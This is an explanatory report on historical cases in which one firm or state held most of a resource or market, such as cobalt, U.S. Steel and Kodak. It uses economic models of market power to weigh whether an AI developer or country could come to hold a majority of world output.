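# Historical cases of one firm or state controlling most of a resource or output, and what they imply for AI

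## What it means to control a majority, and how it is measured

At various times one firm or state has supplied more than half of the world's nutmeg, refined oil, diamonds or telegraph cable. These majorities lasted anywhere from a few years to generations. Their history bears on artificial intelligence because a company or country that led in AI might come to produce most of the world's total output. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively concludes that a country could do so if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. The essay calls this "plausible" but unlikely for a single company. This report covers how earlier firms and states won their majorities, how long they kept them, what ended them, and whether any of this carries over to AI.

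A majority share here means that one firm, state or cartel (a group of sellers who agree on prices or quantities) controls more than half of the supply of one good, or of total output. This definition doesn't specify what total the share is measured against, which causes much confusion.

### Reserves, output, stages of supply and GDP

A country's share of a resource's reserves can differ widely from its share of production, as it does for phosphate rock, the raw material of phosphorus fertilizer. Morocco holds 50 billion of the world's 73 billion tons of reserves, about 68%, according to *Phosphate Rock* (Jasinski, 2026), a US Geological Survey data sheet. But it mined only 36 million of the 250 million tons produced worldwide in 2025, or 14%, while China mined 44% with less than 5% of reserves. Reserves are the deposits that miners could work at a profit today, so estimates change with prices,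 technology and surveying. Jasinski revised the reserves of three countries in the 2026 edition, and puts the world's total resources, a wider category, at more than 300 billion tons. A country with most of the reserves may be in a strong position in fifty years, but a farmer who needs fertilizer this spring depends on whoever is mining now. The gap is narrower in rare earths, where China had about 69% of mine output in 2025 and about half of reserves, according to *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026).

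A country can dominate one stage of production and be almost absent from the next. *Cobalt* (Ewing, 2026) estimates that the Democratic Republic of the Congo mined about 73% of the world's cobalt in 2025. China mined less than 1%. But cobalt ore must be refined before battery makers can use it, and China refined 79% of the world total that year, according to the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026). Both Congo and China can therefore be said to control most of the world's cobalt, so such a claim needs to specify the stage. A stage that everyone needs and few can perform is a chokepoint, and refining is often one. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that the leading refining country's share averaged 72% across the key energy minerals other than rare earths in 2025, up from 70% two years earlier.

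Estimates of a country's share differ even for a single stage of production. IISD (2026), a policy institute, put China's share of refined cobalt at 88.5% in 2024, while the USGS, the US Geological Survey, put it at 82% in 2023. The Cobalt Institute's figure for 2025 is 79%, but most of the 9.5-point gap between it and IISD's figure probably comes from different estimates of world output, not from a fall in China's share. IISD's numbers imply that the world refined about 158,000 tons in 2024, and the Cobalt Institute's imply nearly 229,000 tons for the same year. Since specialists differ by this much on a market they watch closely, a report that a company held 90% of a trade in the nineteenth century deserves a wide margin of error.

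A producer's share of output can also differ from its share of what reaches buyers. In February 2025 Congo's government banned cobalt exports in response to oversupply and low prices. In October it replaced the ban with quotas, which allow up to 96,600 tons a year in 2026 and 2027, or about 42% of what Congolese mines produced in 2025. Congo remained by far the largest producer throughout. But according to the Cobalt Institute, Indonesia, with 14% of mine output, supplied more cobalt in 2025 than Congo exported. It makes sense to treat a country as one seller only when its government, or a cartel of its mining companies, sets a total for all of them. Until then the companies compete with one another, and the national share is only the sum of their separate shares.

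Total output is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up the money value of all goods and services. A firm can control all of a small market and still account for very little of GDP. But a small market can matter more than its size suggests, because much larger industries may depend on it. The IEA estimates that a complete halt to trade in battery-grade graphite would put more than $300 billion a year of production outside China at risk.

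In the market for a single good, 50% is a conventional cutoff for identifying large sellers, but in Forethought's argument about whole economies it is a real threshold. Under the kind of accelerating growth the essay considers, larger trading blocs grow faster than smaller ones. A country with more than half of world output could therefore pull ahead of all the others even if they traded among themselves, while a country with less than half could not.

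### Revenue and value added

Comparisons of companies with countries often set a company's revenue beside a country's GDP. In *Top 200*, Anderson and Cavanagh (2000) reported that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were corporations, and critics of big business repeated the figure widely. UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, called comparing sales with GDP "conceptually flawed" in its 2002 release *Are Transnationals Bigger Than Countries?*

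Adding up firms' revenues counts some output more than once. Suppose a steelmaker sells wire to a tyre maker for $10, the tyre maker sells tyres to a carmaker for $40, and the carmaker sells a car for $100. The revenues add up to $150, but the final product is worth only $100. The wire has been counted three times, as *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?* (De Grauwe and Camerman, 2002) explains with the same chain of products. GDP avoids this by counting only value added, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) defines as gross output minus intermediate inputs, the goods and services used up in production. If the steelmaker bought no inputs, the three firms added $10, $30 and $60, for a total of $100.

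Company accounts seldom state value added, but an outsider can estimate it. The value a firm adds becomes income for its workers or its capital, so UNCTAD sums salaries and benefits, depreciation and amortization (the yearly loss in value of equipment and other assets), and profit before tax.

Corporations are much smaller when measured by value added instead of sales. General Motors had sales of $184.6 billion in 2000 but value added of $42.2 billion. De Grauwe and Camerman found that value added was about 25% of sales across five of the ten biggest corporations, all of them car or oil companies, and about 35% for service companies. Applying those ratios to the other companies on *Fortune* magazine's list of the largest firms, they counted 37 corporations among the 100 largest economies and only two in the top 50. UNCTAD, which started from a different set of companies, counted 29 in the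 top 100. De Grauwe and Camerman admit that the flat ratios are crude. The 25% ratio gives General Motors a value added of $46.2 billion, almost a tenth too high, but sales overstate an industrial company's size about fourfold. Measured by value added, the 100 largest multinationals together produced 4.3% of world GDP in 2000.

A retailer's revenue, like a manufacturer's, needs to be corrected for what the firm pays its suppliers. Walmart had revenue of $713 billion in the year to January 2026 (Vimal, 2026, *Walmart FY26 revenue up 4.7%, unveils $30bn repurchase plan*). In the last quarter of that year, its revenue was $190.7 billion and its cost of sales, which is mainly what a retailer pays for the goods it sells, was $143.6 billion. Walmart's own value added is therefore unlikely to have been more than a quarter of its revenue. An AI developer's revenue needs the same correction, because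 part of it pays for chips, electricity and rented data centres that other firms supply.

### Market share and power over price

A seller has market power when it can keep its price well above its cost. The standard measure, from the economist Abba Lerner, is the gap between price and marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), divided by the price. A result of 0 means the seller charges no more than marginal cost, and 0.5 means half the price is markup. Lerner treated a wider gap as greater monopoly power. Elzinga and Mills explain that the gap a profit-maximizing firm chooses depends only on the elasticity of demand for its own product. Elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity people buy, or supply, when the price changes by one per cent.

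Economists relate market share to control through the dominant-firm model, which they still use in the form George Stigler gave it in 1940. A dominant firm is a seller large enough to set the price. Its small rivals, called the competitive fringe, take that price as given and produce more when it is high. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The "Dominant Firm" and a Competitive Fringe* describes the usual diagram, in which the demand left for the dominant firm is total market demand minus what the fringe supplies.

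When a dominant firm with market share s raises its price by 1%, buyers cut their total purchases by e per cent, where e is the elasticity of total demand. The fringe, which has the remaining 1 − s of the market, expands its output by f per cent, where f is its elasticity of supply. That expansion equals (1 − s)f per cent of the whole market. Both changes reduce the dominant firm's sales, so it loses a volume equal to e + (1 − s)f per cent of the market. Dividing this by s gives the loss as a percentage of the firm's own sales, (e + (1 − s)f) / s, which is the elasticity of demand it faces.

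The rest is a matter of finding the most profitable price. A 1% rise brings in an extra 1% of the price on every unit that the firm still sells. It also costs the firm its margin on every unit that it no longer sells. Profit is at its peak when the gain and the loss are equal, and they are equal when the markup, as a fraction of the price, is one divided by the firm's elasticity. So:

(price − marginal cost) / price = s / (e + (1 − s)f)

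A firm might sell 80% of all units, first over a period too short for anyone to adjust much and then over a longer one.

| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Market share, s | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Elasticity of demand, e | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Elasticity of fringe supply, f | 1 | 5 |
| Units that buyers give up after a 1% price rise | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Units that the fringe adds | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Loss as a percentage of the firm's 80 units | 1.25% | 3.125% |
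| Markup as a fraction of price | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Price as a multiple of marginal cost | 5 | about 1.5 |

With the same 80% of the market, the firm charges five times its cost in one column and about one and a half times its cost in the long-run column. A smaller seller can have more power than the firm has in the long-run column. With a 40% share and e and f both at 0.5, its markup is 0.5, which means it charges twice its cost.

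The elasticities in the formula are those at the price the firm ends up choosing, and they change as the price does. With a demand elasticity of 0.8, the formula gives a complete monopolist a markup of 1.25, which is impossible because it exceeds the entire price. A firm facing that elasticity has not yet reached its best price, and it gains by charging more until buyers start to respond. The table also holds the share at 80% for comparison, but a real firm that charged five times its cost for many years would probably lose share to the fringe. It has to choose between a high price now and a large share later. In the historical cases, a seller that kept a majority for a very long time may therefore have done so partly by never charging very much.

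The cobalt market in 2025 resembled the short-run column. Most cobalt is a by-product of copper or nickel mining, so rival miners cannot easily produce more when its price rises. The price rose by around 130% after Congo restricted exports, and the IEA attributes most of the rise to those restrictions. Buyers can adapt more over a longer period. Battery makers have been cutting the cobalt in each battery, and Ewing notes that cobalt-free batteries based on iron and phosphorus already have a significant share of the Chinese market.

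Economists have also applied the model to AT&T, a former monopoly that ran most of the American telephone system until its break-up in 1984. It kept the long-distance business, where it was still by far the largest carrier. Continuing regulation made it impractical to measure AT&T's own demand elasticity directly, so John Mayo and his co-authors estimated the elasticities of market demand and of rivals' supply, then combined them with market shares using the formula above. They concluded that AT&T lacked significant market power. The result depends heavily on the estimate of how fast rivals could expand, which is also the hardest number to establish for any seller in the more distant past.

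Courts face the same difficulty. Kaplow (1982), in *The Accuracy of Traditional Market Power Analysis and a Direct Adjustment Alternative*, lists market share as one influence on market power, along with substitutes, the output of fringe firms and the entry of new competitors, and notes that judges usually weigh these by intuition. Historians mostly have to do the same, because the surviving records for many older cases include a market share but not the elasticities.

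### Which majorities people remember

The monopolies that come to mind most easily are an unrepresentative sample, because historians are drawn to companies that rose spectacularly or that a court or a war broke apart. Hardly anyone writes about the firm that reached 30% of its market and stalled, which makes a majority look easier to win than it was. The firm that has held 70% of the market in some dull component for forty years also gets little attention, which makes majorities look more fragile than they were.

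The choice of dates can also bias the results. If an author selects each case by its peak, the share will be lower afterwards by definition. And we don't yet know how long a current majority, such as Congo's in mined cobalt, will last, so an average over only the majorities that have ended will tend to understate how long majorities last.

One remedy is to choose the cases by a rule before looking at what happened to them. De Grauwe and Camerman took the 10, 20 and 50 largest industrial companies on *Fortune*'s list for 1980 and followed them to 2000, by which time about half had dropped out. Because they selected companies only by their size in 1980, a company's later fate could not affect whether it was included. Their result is only indirect evidence about majorities, because a company can slip from 48th to 53rd place without losing a customer, and it can be in the top 50 without having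 half of any market.

Most of the yearly figures needed to list world majorities over the past several centuries are missing. The famous cases are still good evidence of what kept rivals out and what eventually let them in, but they are a poor basis for estimating odds. If seven out of ten well-known monopolies fell within fifty years, the next one would not necessarily have a 70% chance of doing so.

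Four facts allow a fair comparison between one majority and another:

- The peak share, and the stage of supply it refers to. "Most of the world's oil" could mean wells, refineries or pipelines.
- The number of years spent above half. A company with 90% for three years and a country with 55% for sixty had very different positions.
- What held the share up. It might be ownership of the only good deposits, lower costs, armed force, a patent, or the expense to customers of switching. In the terms of the model, this is whatever kept e and f low.
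- What brought the share down, whether new suppliers, a substitute, a government, a war, or the seller's own decision to take a high price and let the share go. For a majority that still exists, this entry stays blank.

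## The view that majority shares erode

Many economists expect a firm that has most of a market to lose it eventually, even without government intervention. Either someone invents a better product, or the firm's high prices give rivals the money and motive to grow. Supporters also point out that few of the largest companies of a century ago are still near the top. Some make a similar argument about AI developers, whose models they expect rivals to copy cheaply.

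### Competition from new products

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter (1950) argued in *Creative Destruction* that his colleagues studied the wrong kind of competition, in which firms sell similar goods and undercut each other on price. He thought a new product, technology or way of organizing a business was far more dangerous to an established firm, because it could destroy the firm rather than trim its profits. Neighbourhood shops that keep their prices up have little to fear from another shop of the same kind, but a supermarket or mail-order company can ruin them. Even a firm with no competitors may hold its prices down and improve its product, because it doesn't know who might replace it.

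Schumpeter concluded that monopolies seldom last long enough to matter for an economy's total output. He wrote that a monopoly, especially in manufacturing, is "no cushion to sleep on".

Schumpeter accepted that a monopoly could last if a government supported it. Later evidence from Faccio and McConnell supports him. They found that large firms were hard to replace mainly because of their initial size and their political connections, and that the connections mattered most where regulations kept new firms out. Schumpeter also thought that a single seller could keep its position for decades if it did not behave like a monopolist. So his theory gives good reason to expect that very high prices won't last, but weaker reason to expect that a large market share won't.

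The theory is also hard to test because Schumpeter set no time limit. He wanted to judge capitalism over "decades or centuries", and on that scale even a majority share that has lasted sixty years could still erode.

### High prices and U.S. Steel

A dominant firm can also lose its majority to rivals who make the same product. Stigler (1965), in *The Dominant Firm and the Inverted Umbrella*, argued that the firm may profit from letting this happen. To keep rivals out permanently, it would have to keep its price below their costs. It can often make more money by charging a high price, even though this funds its rivals' expansion and shrinks its share each year.

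Suppose a steel company sells 60 million of the 100 million tons that customers buy each year. It makes steel for $20 a ton, and no rival could build a new mill that made it for less than $22. At a price just under $22 the company keeps its 60 million tons indefinitely and earns about $120 million a year. At $30 it earns $600 million in the first year but then loses 3 million tons of sales to its rivals every year. By the twentieth year it has almost no customers left. Yet it has earned $6.3 billion in all, against $2.4 billion at the lower price. (This assumes that customers buy the same total amount at either price.)

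Stigler's main case was U.S. Steel, which the banker J. P. Morgan assembled in 1901 from what had once been about 180 independent companies. It had a majority of the American market only, and the size of that majority depends on the measure. Reback's *Merger for Monopoly* puts its share of the country's capacity in primary steel, the basic material from which other firms made pipes, wire and rails, at 60%. *Losing to Win* (McCraw and Reinhardt, 1989) puts its share of the American market at two-thirds. But a judge in the later antitrust case calculated that it had 50.1% of domestic business in finished iron and steel, and that this share fell to 40.9% in its first ten years.

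The federal government sued in 1911 to break up U.S. Steel, but the Supreme Court declined to do so in *United States v. United States Steel Corporation* (1920). The majority opinion described the company as "equal or nearly equal" in size and productive power to all its competitors combined, but held that size alone was not an offence. By the 1930s, its market share had fallen to one-third. U.S. Steel barely had a majority when measured by finished products, though it may have had one for about twenty years on broader measures.

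The company's business grew by 40.6% in its first decade, even as its share fell. Together, these figures imply that the domestic market grew by about 72% and that its rivals' combined business doubled.

Investors seem to have expected U.S. Steel's rivals to do well. Reback examined share prices over the ten weeks in 1901 when news of the merger came out. After adjusting for movements in the whole market, he found that shares in the merging companies rose by about 17% and shares in competing steelmakers by about 24%. The competitors' shares should have fallen if investors had thought the merger would mainly make U.S. Steel more efficient. Investors presumably expected U.S. Steel to hold prices up and its competitors to benefit without restricting their own output. But shares in companies that bought steel showed no clear movement, when the prospect of higher prices should have pushed them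 down. The study also leaves out Carnegie Steel, the largest of the merging companies, because it had no publicly traded shares.

It is harder to establish that U.S. Steel deliberately gave up share for profit. Its chairman, Elbert Gary, worked to keep prices steady, and from 1907 he held dinners with rival producers that one trial judge called "pools without penalties". In 1911 Gary told federal investigators that the heads of his subsidiaries had complained that this policy was building up their competitors. That fits Stigler's account of how the company lost share. But McCraw and Reinhardt attribute the policy to Gary's liking for stable prices and his fear of an antitrust suit, and they also blame the lost share on weaknesses in the company's organization.

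The business historian Leslie Hannah (1999), in *Marshall's "Trees" and the Global "Forest"*, doubts that planned decline explains much either. He notes that U.S. Steel's shareholders did worse on average than those of other steel companies from 1912 to 1925. But Stigler's theory also implies that rivals should do better than the firm that holds the price up, so this is weaker evidence against planned decline than it might seem.

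Antitrust law may have accounted for part of the decline. The government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that large combinations lost share so regularly that they might be doing it on purpose, to look better in court. Lamoreaux (2020), in *Bigness in Antitrust*, similarly describes U.S. Steel as letting its share slip below 50% in all its major markets to stay within the law, while limiting entry by other means. If so, market forces alone would have eroded the majority more slowly.

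But steelmakers in other countries also lost share. McCraw and Reinhardt note that British Steel, formed from 14 companies in 1967, fell from about 70% of its home market to 48% in 1980, then recovered to 59% in 1983. Nippon Steel, which never had a majority, fell from 36% of Japan's raw steel in 1967 to 28% in 1984.

U.S. Steel's decline was also typical of large American companies of its time. Caves, Fortunato and Ghemawat (1984), in *The Decline of Dominant Firms, 1905–1929*, studied 42 once-dominant manufacturers and found that their behaviour broadly matched the theory that a firm maximizes its wealth by gradually giving up share. McCraw and Reinhardt cite figures from the same research for 34 companies, whose average share fell from 69% in 1905 to 45% in 1929, or about one percentage point a year. Companies in industries that were harder to enter kept their share for longer, made higher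 profits, or both. Some decline was likely anyway because the companies were chosen for their dominance. At one point a year, the average company would have kept its majority until about 1924.

### How long large firms stay on top

Hannah wanted to know how common decline was among large firms, including forgotten ones. He listed the world's 100 largest mining and manufacturing companies by stock-market value in 1912 and followed them to 1995. He adjusted for the rise in American share prices, so a company that had kept pace with the market would score 1. For companies that had disappeared, he used their value at the time they disappeared.

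The median company scored 0.4. Of the original 100, 48 had disappeared and 29 had been through bankruptcy, nationalization, a break-up or something similar. Only 28 had survived and grown faster than the market, and 19 were still among the world's 100 largest. Procter & Gamble, Du Pont and BP's parent company had each grown more than sevenfold, which raised the average score to between 1.0 and 1.4. Hannah argues that such successes dominate the literature on big business and make giant firms look more durable than they usually are.

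His figures can also support a less pessimistic reading. It took 33 years for a quarter of the 1912 giants to disappear, and about half of them lasted more than eighty, whereas half of the ordinary English companies of the 1880s were gone in about seven. Other companies bought most of the giants that disappeared, and a buyer normally takes over the market share as well. A company can also fall in stock-market rank, or down *Fortune*'s list, without losing market share.

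Data on market leaders are more relevant to market share. Peter Golder, Julie Irwin and Debanjan Mitra identified the leading brand in 125 product categories in seven different years between 1921 and 2010. According to the Advertising Research Foundation's summary, *Key Elements of Long Term Market Leadership*, half of the leaders lost first place within a period that ranged from 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the kind of product. They almost never regained it. However, a brand can lead with only 20% of a market, so these figures don't directly show how long majority shares last.

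### Firms that once looked unassailable

Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, collected cases in which commentators had thought a company's position secure shortly before it collapsed. He wrote in response to calls for tougher antitrust policy against Amazon, Google and other technology companies. These are the shares he gives for eight of his cases:

| Company and market | High point | Later |
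|---|---|---|
| Kodak, film in the US | 94% in 1920, 90% in 1976 | Bankrupt in 2012 |
| Xerox, photocopiers | Nearly 100% in 1970 | 54% in 1978 |
| Netscape, web browsers | About 90% in 1996 | 12% in 2001 |
| Microsoft's Internet Explorer, web browsers | Nearly 88% in 2001 | 3% in 2019 |
| Myspace, social network traffic | 73% in early 2008 | 30% at the end of 2009 |
| Apple's iTunes, music downloads | 72–88% around 2006 | 64% in 2012 |
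| Nokia, mobile phones | 40% in 2007 | 8% in early 2012 |
| Yahoo, web search | 34% in 1997 | 2% in 2019 |

Several of these cases illustrate Schumpeter's point. iTunes still had most of the market for music downloads in 2012, but listeners were moving to streaming, and by 2018 downloads made up only 11% of American music revenue. A Kodak engineer built the first digital camera in 1975, but the company's profits came from film, and it did not make its big push into digital photography until 2001.

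Every one of Bourne's cases ends in a fall, so they can't show how often such companies keep their position, though he denies that they are "cherry-picked". He answers this kind of objection by arguing that newspapers cover the rise of a supposed monopoly much more than its disappearance, so the public tends to overestimate how long monopolies last. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us how long they do last. Nokia and Yahoo also never had half of the markets in the table, and Kodak had most of its market for at least 56 years. The cases do show that a large network of users, low unit costs or a bundled product can't guarantee that a company keeps its position.

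In some of these markets, one dominant company replaced another. Internet Explorer overtook Netscape with the help of Microsoft's dominance in operating systems, and Google's Chrome had about 64% of the browser market by 2019. Google also replaced Yahoo in search, where Google's share was 92%. The same can happen across a whole economy. Time's *The Economy Bigness Competition* reports a study by an economist named Kaplan, who called leadership among big companies "precarious". Steel companies held 30.8% of the assets of the 100 largest American industrial firms in 1909 and only 12% in 1948, while the oil companies' share rose from 8% to 29%. Yet over the same period, the 100 largest firms' share of all corporate assets in their fields rose from 24.6% to 26.7%, and American corporate concentration has risen overall in the past century. When a dominant company loses its position, customers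 may therefore still face a dominant seller.

### AI models as a commodity

To assess who will profit from AI, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj ask whether a developer can stop others from imitating its model, and whether someone else owns a complementary asset, meaning something the developer needs to make or sell its product. According to the economist Joshua Gans, they consider developers weak on both counts. Meta and others have released models that anyone can use, so no developer can easily keep the technology to itself. Developers also need data and compute, and the three economists predict that whoever controls these will control the AI economy, which would place dominance at a different stage of supply from model development.

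Gans agrees that models are easy to imitate, but he doubts that the owners of data and compute will win. In the 1990s he and many others expected the telephone companies to dominate the internet because they owned the lines into people's homes. Google, which did not exist when the debate began, won instead by making it possible to find things online. Gans expects the winner in AI to be whichever company solves the technology's biggest problem, but he says he doesn't know what that problem is. This makes today's leaders look vulnerable, though Gans thinks it is inevitable that some company will win.

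Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes further, arguing that the most capable general-purpose models are already a commodity. He notes that developers train mostly on public text, and that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, now match the leading closed ones. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. It matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning for a reported training cost of under $6 million, using techniques the company published. Grogan expects running models to become infrastructure, with most of the profit going to cloud companies and firms that build applications. Amazon, for example, invested $8 billion in the AI developer Anthropic, which spends heavily on Amazon's chips and cloud services.

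In the dominant-firm model, open-weight AI models make the competitive fringe very responsive to price. If a developer with 60% of the market raises its prices, any company with spare computers can offer an open model. With a demand elasticity of 1.5 and a fringe supply elasticity of 20, the developer's most profitable markup is only about 6% of its price.

This assumes that customers regard the open model as just as good. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so Grogan's claim that they have caught up is too strong. DeepSeek's cost figure also leaves out its earlier research and experiments. Grogan himself says progress now depends more on training after the initial run and on the compute a model uses while it answers. Both cost money, and a company with more compute can do more of each.

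Even if models become a commodity, one company could still supply most of them at a thin margin, much as a power company does with electricity. Schumpeter named public utilities as an exception to his general rule.

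## The view that majority shares can last

A public utility can keep its customers because a government bars competitors. But a firm may be able to hold most of a market without that help if each customer it wins makes the next one easier to win, or if catching up would cost a rival more than it could earn back. Economists have described several ways this could happen, and some expect it to happen in AI.

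### Increasing returns to adoption

Some technologies get better as more people adopt them, because engineers learn from their use or because users benefit from one another. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that when two such technologies compete, chance can decide which one takes the whole market.

In his model, buyers arrive one at a time, and each buys one of two technologies, A or B, and keeps it. Suppose the buyers are drivers choosing between two kinds of car. City drivers start out preferring A and country drivers start out preferring B. There are equally many of each, and they arrive in random order. Each car is also worth a little more to a buyer for every person who already has one of the same kind. For a city driver:

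value of A = a + r × (earlier buyers of A)

value of B = b + r × (earlier buyers of B)

Here a and b are what cars A and B would be worth to a city driver if nobody else had one, and r is the benefit that each earlier buyer of a car adds. A city driver switches to B when B leads by more than (a − b) / r buyers. If city drivers prefer A by 2 units and each earlier buyer adds 0.1, they switch once B is more than 20 buyers ahead. If country drivers prefer B just as strongly, they switch to A once A is more than 20 buyers ahead.

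At first everyone buys the car they naturally prefer, so the lead moves up or down by one at random. Eventually chance puts one car 21 buyers ahead, which takes 441 buyers on average. From then on both groups buy that car, and its lead grows with every sale. If A reaches that lead with the 441st buyer, it has sold 231 cars and B has sold 210. A then has only about 52% of the market, but its share will approach 100% as more people buy.

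The car whose supporters have the weaker preference can still win. If country drivers prefer B by only 1 unit, they switch to A once it is 11 ahead, but B still wins about one time in three.

A government that wanted to rescue B, the losing car, would have to act quickly. Just after the market tips towards A, a subsidy slightly above 0.1 units per buyer would bring country drivers back to B. After another 100 sales, A would be 121 sales ahead, and the subsidy would have to exceed 10.1 units per buyer.

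Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology or set its price. If a company owned A, it could by then charge 10 units more than the price of B without losing any country drivers. Unlike Stigler's dominant firm, which loses share whenever its price lets rivals expand, this company would keep its share until its premium outweighed the benefit of its lead. Technology companies noticed this implication. Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, said the company launched the programming language Java "based on Arthur's ideas", according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

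The result depends on the benefits continuing to grow. If they stop at 1.5 units, after the fifteenth buyer, no lead can overcome a preference of 2 units, and the two cars share the market. Arthur pointed out this possibility in an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). A newcomer could also enter the market with a product that was better by more than the leader's accumulated benefit, as Schumpeter would expect.

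Lock-in, where users stay with a product because a better rival isn't worth the money or effort of switching, also doesn't necessarily give any firm a majority. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have turned out better than petrol ones with as much development, but any company could build a petrol car. A firm profits from lock-in only if it owns what users are locked into. Arthur's theory would be weaker if leading technologies often lost to rivals that were only slightly better, and economists' disputes about IBM, Microsoft and the typewriter keyboard are partly about whether this happens.

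### When firms can buy quality

Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), argued that a growing market often doesn't make room for more firms or reduce large market shares. Whether it does depends on the industry's sunk costs, which are costs that a firm can't recover if it leaves. Technology sometimes sets these costs, as when every producer needs a plant of a certain size. Sutton called them endogenous when firms choose how much to spend, for example on advertising or research, to make customers value the product more.

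In a simple version of his model, customers spend a total of S and N equal firms compete for it. Each firm earns S/N² before it pays its fixed costs, and new firms enter until those earnings just cover the fixed costs. If every firm needs a $1 billion plant, a market of $16 billion supports four firms, and one of $64 billion supports eight.

Now suppose firms can also spend money to improve their products, and that each 1% improvement requires 4.5% more fixed spending. A firm that improves its product by 1% while its rivals stand still raises its earnings by 2(N − 1)²/N per cent. With eight firms that is about 12%, so every firm has a strong reason to spend more. But when they all spend more, none gains on the others and they all lose money. Firms leave until only four remain. A 1% improvement then raises earnings by 4.5%, the same percentage it adds to fixed spending, so firms no longer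 gain by spending more.

The size of the market doesn't appear in that formula. A larger market therefore leads to more spending by the same number of firms:

| Customers' total spending | Firms, if each needs a $1 billion plant | Firms, if they can buy quality | Fixed spending per firm, if they can buy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | 4 | 4 | $1 billion |
| $64 billion | 8 | 4 | $4 billion |
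| $256 billion | 16 | 4 | $16 billion |
| $1,024 billion | 32 | 4 | $64 billion |

By the last row each firm spends 64 times as much as in the first, for a product about 2.5 times as good.

Robinson and Chiang (1996) compared markets with the two kinds of sunk cost, and their results support most of Sutton's predictions. The minimum level of concentration was higher where firms chose how much to spend, and it fell less as markets grew. In relatively large markets, escalating spending blocked entry altogether.

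However, each of the four firms in the example has only 25% of the market. Even if a 1% improvement in quality cost only 1% more, the formula would give two firms with half the market each. Sutton's argument explains why a few firms might keep a market to themselves, but one of them needs another advantage to get a majority. The argument also assumes that customers will pay for quality. If many are content with a cheaper product, small firms can survive by selling it to them, which is roughly what the suppliers of open-weight AI models hope to do.

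### Economies of scale and scope

A firm has economies of scale when its cost per unit falls as it sells more. Suppose it costs $1 billion to develop a product and $5 a year to serve each customer. In the first year, a company with 100 million customers spends $15 per customer, while a rival with 25 million spends $45. The large company can make a profit charging $20, a price that would ruin the small one. If one supplier can always serve the market more cheaply than two, economists call the market a natural monopoly.

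Growth can shrink this advantage. If both companies get ten times as many customers and development still costs $1 billion, their costs per customer fall to $6 and $9. The rival's disadvantage stays large only if development costs grow with the market, as they do in Sutton's theory.

Economies of scope arise when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could make one each. A firm that has already paid for the shared part of the work can enter a neighbouring market at a cost that a newcomer can't match.

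If scale had become more important, large firms should have grown relative to small ones. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, looked for this in American tax statistics going back to 1918. They estimated the share held by the largest corporations from the published number of corporations in each size class and their total assets, sales or income. The top 1% of corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. The top 0.1%'s share rose from 47% to 88% over the same period. The top 1%'s share of sales rose from 60% in 1959, when those figures start, to 80%.

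The timing varied by industry. These are the average shares of assets held by the top 1% in each decade:

| | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

In an earlier draft, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2021) found that concentration rose when and where industries invested heavily in research and information technology. This is consistent with fixed spending favouring large firms, though large firms may also be able to afford more research.

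These figures do not show that majorities last. The top 1% comprised about 58,000 corporations in 2010, so together they can hold nearly everything without any single firm holding much. Individual tax returns are confidential, so the data can't show whether the same firms stayed on top. Hannah found that nearly half of the giants of 1912 had disappeared by 1995, but the share held by whichever firms are largest at the time can rise steadily despite such turnover. A big firm may also grow by entering new markets, which makes the economy more concentrated and each market less so. Kwon and colleagues make no claim about market power, and they found no long-term trend in profits as a share of sales.

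But the figures are evidence against a general tendency for small firms to take business from large ones. Although U.S. Steel's share fell, American production as a whole did not become more evenly spread among firms.

### AI developers and natural monopoly

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argues that the market for the most capable AI models has strong economies of both scale and scope. A developer pays a very large fixed cost to train a model, a smaller one to adapt it to each use, and relatively little each time someone uses it. The same model can correct prose, plan a holiday or find errors in software. Training costs have also been rising fast, so a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra call this "a growing force towards natural monopoly".

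They add that the market is growing too, and that they don't know whether costs or expected profits will grow faster. Spending on compute for leading models had roughly tripled each year. In the simple model above, where each firm earns S/N², the number of developers would hold steady only if customers' spending also tripled each year. If it merely doubled, a market that supported eight developers would support about four after three years. Signs of such a decline appeared in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with other start-ups.

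Korinek and Vipra think Arthur's mechanism is weaker for AI models than for social networks, because a ChatGPT user gains little when another person joins. Developers can learn from their users' conversations, but this is not the main way they improve their models. Habit matters more, since people tend to stay with a product they know.

The leading developer might have another advantage, because it can use its best model to help build the next one. If each lead produces a larger one, that developer could pull steadily further ahead. This could be the extra advantage needed for Sutton's theory to predict a majority share. The lead would keep growing only while the models improve at least as fast as further progress gets harder.

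The history that Korinek and Vipra record doesn't fit their prediction very well so far. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a significant technical lead. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, which both relied on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had released models that ranked above the original GPT-4 in comparisons by users. One of them, xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices were so low that many observers thought the leading developers barely covered the cost of running their models.

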